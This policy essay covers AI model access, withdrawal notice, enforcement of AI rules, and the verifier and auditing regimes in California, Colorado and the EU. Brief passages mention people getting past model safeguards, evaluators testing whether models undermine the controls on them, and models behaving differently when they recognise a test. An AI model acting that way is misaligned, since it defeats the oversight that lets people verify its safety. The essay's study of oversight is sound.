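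AI providers sometimes deny access because of a customer's country or owner. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by businesses from China and certain other countries, even if they operate elsewhere. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access, whatever it used the model for.

Shortages of computing power are harder to document, because developers rarely announce that they have moved capacity from one customer to another. One partial example is Windsurf, a small rival of Cursor. In June 2025, Windsurf's chief executive said Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Press reports had said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that computing power was short and the company wanted to reserve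 it for lasting partners. The case involves both rivalry and scarcity, so it does not show that Anthropic favoured larger buyers because of their size.

A developer can keep a model available but restrict part of it for safety. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gives the full capability only to a small group of testers. This doesn't affect someone who uses Astra to write letters, but a security consultant who tests hospital networks may lose the main feature she wanted.

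Users can also lose a service because of a government order. In June 2026, after concerns that people could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. On 26 June, more than 100 approved American organisations and government agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, although limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

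American customers thus lost service under an order that did not apply to them, because Anthropic had no way to apply it only to foreign customers. Better identity checks would have protected the American customers, though with some loss of privacy. The checks would not have helped the foreign customers targeted by the order, who had done nothing wrong.

Losing access to a model is hardest on organisations that rely on only one. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper told ITPro that large companies have more money to invest in a range of models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on the same frontier models. He advises preparing a fallback, which is sound, but a small charity may be unable to afford building and testing everything twice.

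### Notice, preservation and portability

Notice gives customers time to find and test a replacement. How much they need depends on what they use the model for. A charity that uses a model to translate official letters for recent immigrants might want its translators to check 600 sample letters before it trusts a new model. At ten minutes each, that is 100 hours of work. If two part-time translators can each spare 20 hours a week, the check takes two and a half weeks, which is longer than a 14-day notice period. Fixing the problems and checking again could take another two weeks.

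Anthropic promises business customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That would be enough for the charity if it heard on the first day, but many organisations buy AI through another software company. If that company spends seven weeks choosing a replacement before it tells its customers, the charity has only 11 days left.

Even with advance notice, users still lose access to a model when it is retired. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, partly because it is unsure whether models have interests that matter morally. With the weights preserved, researchers could study an old model later, and Anthropic could bring it back.

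However, customers cannot use a model whose weights are only in storage. Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception and kept it available to paying subscribers. Publishing an old model's weights would also keep it available, but the developer could not then withdraw it. The commitment is also voluntary and would end if the company did, so a bankrupt developer's models could disappear when customers most needed them.

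Other rules let customers take their data elsewhere. The GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a format another service can read, if the company processes it by automated means and does so with their consent or under a contract with them. This should cover much of what a user types to a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers the chatbot's replies.

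The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a broader right to switch, and probably covers many hosted AI services. A provider can require at most two months' notice. It must normally complete the transfer within 30 days and then give the customer at least 30 more to retrieve data. From January 2027, it can no longer charge for switching. These rules were written to help customers leave a provider that wants to keep them, whereas Cursor wanted to stay with a provider that did not want to keep it.

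Portability also covers the data but not the model. The charity could take its letters, instructions and past translations to a competitor, but the new model might handle the same instructions differently. If the charity had paid to adapt the old model to its own work, the provider might keep the adapted weights, because the Data Act lets it withhold its trade secrets.

If a company changes a digital service and makes it more than slightly worse for an EU consumer, she can also usually end the contract within 30 days at no cost. The company can avoid this by letting her keep the old version at no extra charge. That gives a developer some reason to keep a popular model, but the subscriber who wanted GPT-4o would probably get a partial refund rather than the model.

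### A duty to serve

A stronger approach would treat AI developers somewhat like telephone companies. A 1934 US law requires telephone companies to serve customers on reasonable request and bars them from discriminating unreasonably between customers. Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed similar rules for parts of the AI industry in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Such a rule could have required OpenAI to give a better reason for cutting off Cursor than Cursor's choice of owner. Ordinary US competition law is much less helpful, because courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival.

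The rule would also have to specify how to divide computing power in a shortage. Suppose a developer can supply 1,000 units, one large buyer wants 900, and 200 small customers want one each. If the developer serves the large buyer first, only 100 units remain and half of the small customers get nothing. If it cuts everyone by the same proportion, the large buyer gets about 818 units and each small customer gets about 0.91. The second result seems fairer, but the large buyer may have paid in advance to build the data centre, and a developer that could not promise priority might find it harder to raise that money.

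A duty to serve would not keep an old model available either, because a developer that retires a model for everyone is not discriminating between customers. The duty makes most sense for a company with few competitors. A customer who can find a similar model elsewhere within a few weeks needs enough time to switch more than a right to continued service.

### CalCompute

Governments can also provide computing power themselves. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud service meant to widen access to AI, but the work depends on funding from the legislature. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's expert panel proposed raising the money through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, but the surcharge is only a recommendation.

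The surcharge may not raise much. If companies paid auditors $100 million a year and the state added a 10% surcharge, CalCompute would receive $10 million. At $2 an hour for each advanced chip, that would rent about 570 chips for a year, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands. These figures are invented, but audit fees would have to be very large to support a service that could compete with commercial ones. A surcharge would also make audits more expensive, giving companies a reason to buy as little auditing as the law allowed.

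Even a small public service could be valuable to university researchers and charities. The translation charity could use CalCompute to run an open-weight model that no developer could retire. But CalCompute could not offer GPT-4o or Claude unless their developers agreed. The charity would also depend on a budget vote instead of a company's plans, and the state could run out of money or decide to serve someone else.

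### Wide access and safety

Most of these instruments make it harder to withdraw a service, but safety rules sometimes require withdrawing one quickly. The conflict is greatest for capabilities such as hacking, which some people may need for defence and others want for attack.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a model's full hacking ability. Ten are criminals, and each of the others would gain $20,000 by using it to find and fix weaknesses. If the developer checks applicants, it stops nine of the criminals but also wrongly refuses about 500 honest applicants (5%).

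Compared with letting everyone in, checking costs the 500 honest people a total of $10 million and stops nine criminals, so it is worthwhile if each criminal would do more than about $1.1 million of damage. Compared with refusing everyone, checking gives about 9,490 honest users a total benefit of $190 million but admits one criminal. It is worthwhile if that criminal would do less than $190 million of damage; if the damage would be greater, the developer should refuse everyone.

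People who favour wide access tend to assume that the damage is limited and that defenders gain a lot. People who favour restrictions worry about a single attack on a hospital system or a power grid, which could easily cause more than $190 million in damage. Both could be right about different capabilities, so a restriction should be limited to specified capabilities and leave the rest of the model available. OpenAI's approach to Astra does this better than the June order, which cut off foreign nationals even from ordinary uses such as help with a spreadsheet.

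The developer also has to consider who the 500 wrongly refused people are, since they are unlikely to be a random group. A bank has a legal department that can complete an application, while a freelance tester or a small foreign hospital may have no proof that a developer recognises. If only large organisations pass the check, they get better defences and attackers turn to smaller ones. A person with authority to approve unusual applicants would correct some of these refusals.

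Secret criteria make such mistakes harder to correct. Slaughter and May describe a classified US process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and warn that developers may have little idea where the threshold is. Some test details could help an attacker, so the government has a reasonable case for keeping them secret. But it could still publish the type of risk that justifies a restriction and let a judge or an independent official see the rest.

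### A model access clause

A law or contract could combine several of these protections. The following draft is for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that a small company need not run an old model it cannot afford:

1. This clause protects everyone who pays for a hosted AI model, including those who buy it through another company. People who use it free of charge are entitled to notice and to a copy of their data.
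2. The developer must give 90 days' written notice before it withdraws or replaces a model, ends a customer's access, or removes a capability. Customers who have registered a use in health care or emergency services get 180 days. A company that resells the model must pass on the notice within five days.
3. During the notice period, the developer must keep the price and usage limits unchanged. Customers must be able to export their instructions, inputs and outputs until 30 days after access ends.
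4. The developer may give less notice only to obey a legal order, to prevent serious harm, or to stop a customer's fraud, misuse or non-payment. It must restrict no more than necessary and give written reasons. Low demand, cost and a change in the customer's ownership are not exceptions.
5. The developer makes the first decision. A customer who objects can reach a named person with power to restore access, who must answer within two working days. If they still disagree, an independent adjudicator decides within ten working days. Access continues in the meantime unless the developer is relying on a legal order or a risk of serious harm.

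Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that it will retire a model on 15 March, because few people use the model and the developer needs the servers. Neither reason qualifies for an exception, so the model must stay available until 30 May. The charity buys its translation tool from a software company, which must pass on the notice by 6 March. That leaves the charity 85 days, and it needs about 32.

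The developer has to run the model for 76 days longer than it planned. If this costs $50,000 a day, the total is $3.8 million. With 200,000 remaining subscribers, that is $19 each, or roughly one month's subscription. If only 2,000 people still use the model, the cost is $1,900 each, and the clause looks less reasonable. An adjudicator could be allowed to approve a shorter period in such cases, as long as the developer paid for customers to move.

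The clause does less for a subscriber who is attached to the model's manner. She gets 76 more days and a copy of her conversations, but she still loses the model. To prevent that, the law would have to require developers to preserve old models and keep offering them at a price that covers the cost.

The test becomes harder to apply if the developer says it is retiring the model for safety. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering users, and several families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the model encouraged relatives who later killed themselves. Under the fourth paragraph, a developer could give 14 days' notice if that was necessary to prevent serious harm. The adjudicator might ask why it was safe to wait 14 days but not 90. The developer could reply that losing the model overnight might also harm vulnerable users, so a short notice period was the least dangerous choice.

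That reply might justify removing the model from a chat app within 14 days, but not taking it from a charity that only translates letters. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to software developers for the time being, so a narrower measure was possible.

A developer could evade the clause by labeling every model a "preview" and saying that customers should never have relied on it, so the adjudicator would have to look at how the developer sold the model and for how long. The clause could also lead developers to release fewer models, since each one would bring a 90-day commitment. Most customers might accept fewer models in exchange for knowing that the one they build on in March will still be available in May.

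## Enforcing the requirements

A clause promising customers 90 days' notice protects them only if the developer would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. That depends on who can start a case, what evidence they can get and what they can impose.

| Means | Who starts it | What they can see | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint | Logs and documents that it demands | Fines; orders to fix or withdraw a system |
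| Attorney general | The attorney general, often after complaints or press reports | Documents obtained by subpoena or in court | Penalties and changes through a court; settlements |
| Private suit | Someone who suffered harm and can afford to sue | Little at first, more if a court orders disclosure | Damages, sometimes an order to stop |
| Outside audit | Usually the company that hires the auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing directly, but others can act on the report |
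| Purchasing condition | The buyer | Whatever the seller must hand over to win the contract | Refusal to buy, or cancellation |
| Voluntary pledge | The company itself | Everything, if it looks | Nothing, apart from bad publicity |

A regulator can demand records before any victim comes forward, which matters when victims don't know that software harmed them. An attorney general can do much the same but must also police the rest of the economy. The California Legislature made the state's Attorney General responsible for enforcing the penalties in SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers, so an Attorney General with no interest in AI could leave much of the law unenforced.

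Private lawsuits don't depend on an official's priorities, but they work badly for small losses. If a faulty chatbot costs 100,000 customers $50 each, the losses total $5 million, but few of those customers would hire a lawyer to recover $50. A class action can combine their claims, unless their contracts require them to arbitrate individually.

A government buyer has an easier task because it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. It can require logs or a working off switch in the contract and buy elsewhere if the seller refuses. But buyers can use this power for any purpose, including to set conditions on what a model says rather than on whether people can oversee it. For example, the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that frontier models bought by the government reflect "objective truth" instead of ideological bias, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI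 Action Plan* (2025).

### What a penalty has to exceed

A hypothetical company automates a million decisions a year and must have a person review each one. If a proper review takes 126 seconds and a reviewer costs $40 an hour, each review costs $1.40, and the company saves $1.4 million a year by skipping them. If it has a 5% chance of getting caught, a $10 million penalty costs it only $500,000 on average. The penalty would have to exceed $28 million ($1.4 million ÷ 0.05) for skipping reviews to cost more than it saves.

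If the regulator caught half of all offenders, a fine of more than $2.8 million would be enough. Catching more offenders is usually a better deterrent than raising the fine, since a judge may hesitate to fine one company $28 million for saving $1.4 million. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which would lower the necessary fine. It also assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum, which is unlikely.

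Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for breaking most duties on high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, far more than the invented company's $28 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million. If a euro is treated as equal to a dollar, that fine would deter the company from skipping review only if the chance of getting caught were above about 9%.

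Small businesses face the lower of the two figures. A business with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, which is less than it would save by skipping the reviews, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The regulator could still order it to stop using the system, and a small company would probably fear that more.

The U.S. House of Representatives draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is still a bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the general rules, for example by having no working switch. The maximum would rise to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The company would first get a hearing, and the secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, whether the company had reported it voluntarily, and whether it had tried to comply.

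Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The figure is uncertain, but if it is right, OpenAI takes in about $192 million a day. A $20 million fine would be about 10% of a day's revenue, and OpenAI would take in $2 million roughly every 15 minutes. A company that thought an order was mistaken might prefer to pay fines for a few days rather than switch off its main product. But the secretary could also refer the case to the US Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order, and defying a court is much riskier than paying a fine.

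A European fine of 3% on a turnover of $70 billion would be $2.1 billion, equal to 105 days of the bill's highest daily penalty. The actual European maximum would be lower for a company growing this fast, because the Act bases the maximum on the previous financial year's turnover.

Under daily fines, a company that went a year without a switch could owe $730 million, so even a 5% chance of getting caught would mean an expected fine of $36.5 million. The draft weakens this deterrent by forgiving any "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of its discovery. A switch that had been broken for a year might qualify, and if the company never tested it, the 30 days would not start until an inspector found the fault.

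### New York's hiring law

The fines in New York City's Local Law 144 also look adequate on paper. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares the rates at which the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio is 0.75. The law does not forbid software with a low ratio, and relies largely on publicity to make employers fix the disparity.

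The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used unaudited software every day for a year could owe $546,500. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure) and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is about $27,000, so the audit is cheaper.

Few employers seem to have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot distinguish an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null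 compliance".

The New York State Comptroller's office then examined the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The agency relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line were misdirected. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

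A higher fine would have changed little, because the agency made little effort to find violations and missed most of the likely ones when it did check. Complaints don't reveal many violations of this law, since rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. The same agency has now proposed the rule on reaching a human in customer service, which should be easier to enforce because an inspector can call a company and try to reach a person.

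### Two California laws on verifiers

Checking a developer's safeguards takes skill. Governments could hire people who can do it, or rely on independent verifiers. California has chosen to organise the verifiers first, and Governor Newsom signed two laws about them on 9 September 2026.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also decide on grounds for suspending or removing them, such as careless security or misleading reports. A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

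SB 813 does not require companies to hire a verifier. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A company might still want an audit in case someone sues it, because the law makes an audit that followed the agency's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that the company's AI caused harm. Verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but they do not have to give it their findings on individual companies.

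A more ambitious earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting existing law and a higher one for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California has also backed away from compulsory audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required them every year. SB 53 originally required them from 2030, but its supporters removed that requirement to answer opponents, according to another Assembly analysis.

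The second law, AB 1405 (summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), regulates auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. The state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. Auditors must avoid financial and business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

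The rule on auditors changing jobs became weaker as the bill advanced. Earlier versions barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them from seeking or accepting a job at the company "while participating in the audit". Auditors can apparently apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, which gives those hoping to do so a reason to be lenient.

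The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, estimated that running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, but for now a company can use any evaluator or none at all.

### Who pays, and who gets invited back

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares evaluators to bond-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports both comments. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, similarly told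 a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free access to their products, but it has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Banning fees would therefore not remove the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with AI companies, because evaluators need access at least as much as money.

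An evaluator that cannot turn down work also has to accept short deadlines. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and published the details, so readers could at least judge how much to rely on the test.

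Some of these ties are hard to avoid. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and people who understand frontier models have usually worked with those who build them. A law that forbade every connection might leave nobody competent to do the audits.

Making audits compulsory would give evaluators more bargaining power, because companies could no longer refuse to be audited. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires one, Jefferson Public Radio reports. That is a reason to specify the access and time an evaluator must have, so that even a minimal assessment is useful.

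### Licensing verifiers and assigning them

California's November 2026 report proposes changing who chooses the verifier. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and use, according to the Governor of California. It would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. CalMatters reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies. UA.News reports that verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, a large step beyond SB 813's annual report on methods. These proposals would all require legislation.

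The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

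The researchers changed several things at once, so assignment alone might achieve less. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a test of whether a model would escape its environment, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. California would need its own specialists to check the verifiers' work, or a careless verifier could keep its licence for years.

Siegel-Singh has suggested that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. A fund would help with the fees but not with access, so the law would also have to stop a company from turning away a verifier that had embarrassed it.

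A bipartisan group of six US House members proposed a similar federal system in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun letting evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture separately works with Anthropic to encourage companies to use Anthropic's AI tools, so it has a commercial reason to want Anthropic to look safe. By mid-October, Anthropic had given a six-person team from METR the same access as employees. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access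 to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs as saying "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he welcomed the step.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. The four organizations can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

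Apollo obtained its publication terms from OpenAI without the backing of a law. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the deal falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give them employee-level access.

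HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) supports that criticism. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

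That restriction matters because a worried employee can tell an assessor where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, their former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to assessors. California's November report would extend the state's protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

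### The White House accord

OpenAI says these assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord, which it signed on 29 September 2026 along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

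On 3 December, the White House and the companies that signed the AI accord set dates for parts of it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

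These dates are much earlier than California's. If the companies keep to them, all six will have an auditor a year before the state has to decide who qualifies as one. A voluntary deal can move this fast partly because it leaves the difficult questions to the companies. The published milestones do not specify how long the auditor will have, what it may see or whether its findings will be public. A company could apparently meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that also helps sell its products.

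Nobody outside a company can enforce the accord directly, but breaking it could have legal consequences. If a company tells the public that it is keeping the accord when it isn't, an attorney general can sue for deception, as California has done over OpenAI's earlier assurances about its experiments. Such a suit works best when the promise is precise, because a court could check whether a company hired an external auditor by 31 December. A company that only said it aimed to hold a board meeting has broken no promise if the meeting never happens.

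## How commercial and competitive pressure weakens the requirements

A company that keeps promises like those in the White House accord may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. Competition also affects binding rules, because companies that expect to lose money under a rule ask legislators to soften, postpone or repeal it.

### A game with two lenders

Suppose two lenders, Alder and Birch, both employ people to review their software's loan refusals. In this invented example, each earns a profit of 10 if both keep their reviewers. If only Alder drops them, it can cut its interest rates and take customers from Birch, so Alder earns 14 and Birch earns 4. If both drop them, neither can undercut the other and both lose some customers through mistaken refusals, so each earns 7.

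| Alder's choice | Alder's profit if Birch keeps review | Alder's profit if Birch drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Keep review | 10 | 4 |
| Drop review | 14 | 7 |
| Drop review and pay a penalty of 5 | 9 | 2 |

Without a penalty, Alder earns more by dropping review whether Birch keeps it (14 instead of 10) or drops it (7 instead of 4). Birch faces the same choice, so both drop review and earn 7 each, when they would have earned 10 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Critch and Russell's production web describes a similar situation with many more companies.

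A penalty of 5 makes keeping review the better choice for Alder, because dropping it earns 9 instead of 10, or 2 instead of 4. Any penalty above 4 would be enough if the lenders were certain to pay it.

The lenders also benefit from this rule, since each earns 10 instead of 7. An industry can therefore have good reason to support a rule that binds all its members. But each lender would earn 14 if the rule bound only its rival, so each also has a reason to ask for an exemption.

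Now suppose Birch moves somewhere the rule does not apply but keeps lending to the same customers. It drops review, pays no penalty, and draws many borrowers away from lenders that still have review. Alder keeps review because it earns 4 that way and would earn only 2, after the penalty, without it. But it would earn 7 if the legislature repealed the rule, so it could spend anything less than 3 on lobbying for repeal and still come out ahead if the lobbying succeeded.

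These conclusions depend on the numbers in the example. If customers cared enough about review to avoid a lender without it, Alder might keep its reviewers even if no law required it. If each lender earned 12 when both dropped review, they would have no shared interest in the rule, though their applicants would still want it.

### Narrower wording in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive US state law on discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). Legislators first delayed its start date from February to June 2026, and the state never enforced it. In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. The table compares the two laws.

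| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, a risk programme and yearly impact assessments | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Explaining an adverse decision | The main reasons, and how far the AI contributed | A plain description of the decision and the AI's role |
| Human review on appeal | "If technically feasible", unless an appeal is against the person's interests | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
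| What counts as review | Not defined | Defined in detail |
| Discrimination discovered later | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No such duty |

The small change in the wording on human review allows lenders to consider its cost. Under the 2024 law, few lenders could have said that review was technically impossible, because they can almost always have a person read a file. Under the "commercially reasonable" wording, a lender that expects to earn $30 from a loan could call a proper review unreasonable if it costs $40 in staff time. It could do so even if the applicant needs the money to repair the car she drives to work, since the statute does not specify whose interests count.

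The attorney general's office has tried to limit this exception through regulations. Its August draft listed factors for judging what is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that the draft presumed in favour of review when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the rules adopted in November specify when a company can decline a request. The rules make the exception harder to abuse, but a later attorney general could rewrite them without asking the legislature.

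The new law is stronger than the old one in some respects. A reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that a company cannot escape the law just by having a person check each output. Ana, the warehouse worker in the earlier example, could therefore ask for a second review even if her manager had carefully considered the first decision and got it wrong. The law also voids contracts that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's unlawful discrimination, which makes it harder for large suppliers to push this risk onto their customers.

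Enforcement is likely to be weak, though. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the first year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Companies had asked for a narrower law and got only part of what they wanted. BSA (2024), a software trade group, proposed edits to the first law that would limit it to systems whose specific purpose was to make important decisions about people. The replacement limits developers' duties in a similar way, but it still covers a lender or employer that uses a general tool for such a decision. Pressure also came from outside business. Mondaq notes that some consumer advocates criticised the first law, and the National Law Review's *The Colorado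 AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the rewrite partly to the Trump administration.

### The court order in Colorado

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the first law. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) lists four claims by xAI: that the law interfered with its freedom of speech by forcing it to change its chatbot's answers, regulated business outside Colorado, used vague terms, and discriminated by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later.

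On 27 April, a magistrate judge limited enforcement of Colorado's AI law. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that xAI and the attorney general both requested the order, so it was an agreement to wait, not a ruling that the law was invalid. The order also applies to the law's replacement. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general may not begin enforcement until 14 days after the court decides.

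Lawyers' accounts differ on whether the attorney general can eventually pursue violations that occur during the waiting period. According to Mondaq, he only has to wait before he acts. According to Legal 500, the order permanently bars him from pursuing those violations. If Legal 500 is right, a company that refuses every request for human review in January 2027 may never face a state penalty for it.

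Colorado adopted the rules in late November, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), so xAI must decide before the end of December. Its case may now be harder because the replacement omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was central to the original complaint. xAI would have to focus on what remains, such as the required notices.

### Delay in the European Union

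EU lawmakers kept most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but postponed them. The rules for uses such as credit scoring and hiring now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the change. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. Lawmakers say these delays made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. They adopted the change on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the first deadline.

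Late standards are a good reason for some delay, because a developer that guesses how to test for automation bias may have to redo the work once the standard appears. But many duties don't depend on a standard, such as keeping logs for six months or giving an overseer the authority to reject a recommendation. Lawmakers could have introduced these duties on time and postponed the rest.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring program sold in November 2027 could remain exempt for years, whereas under the original dates it would have been covered from the start.

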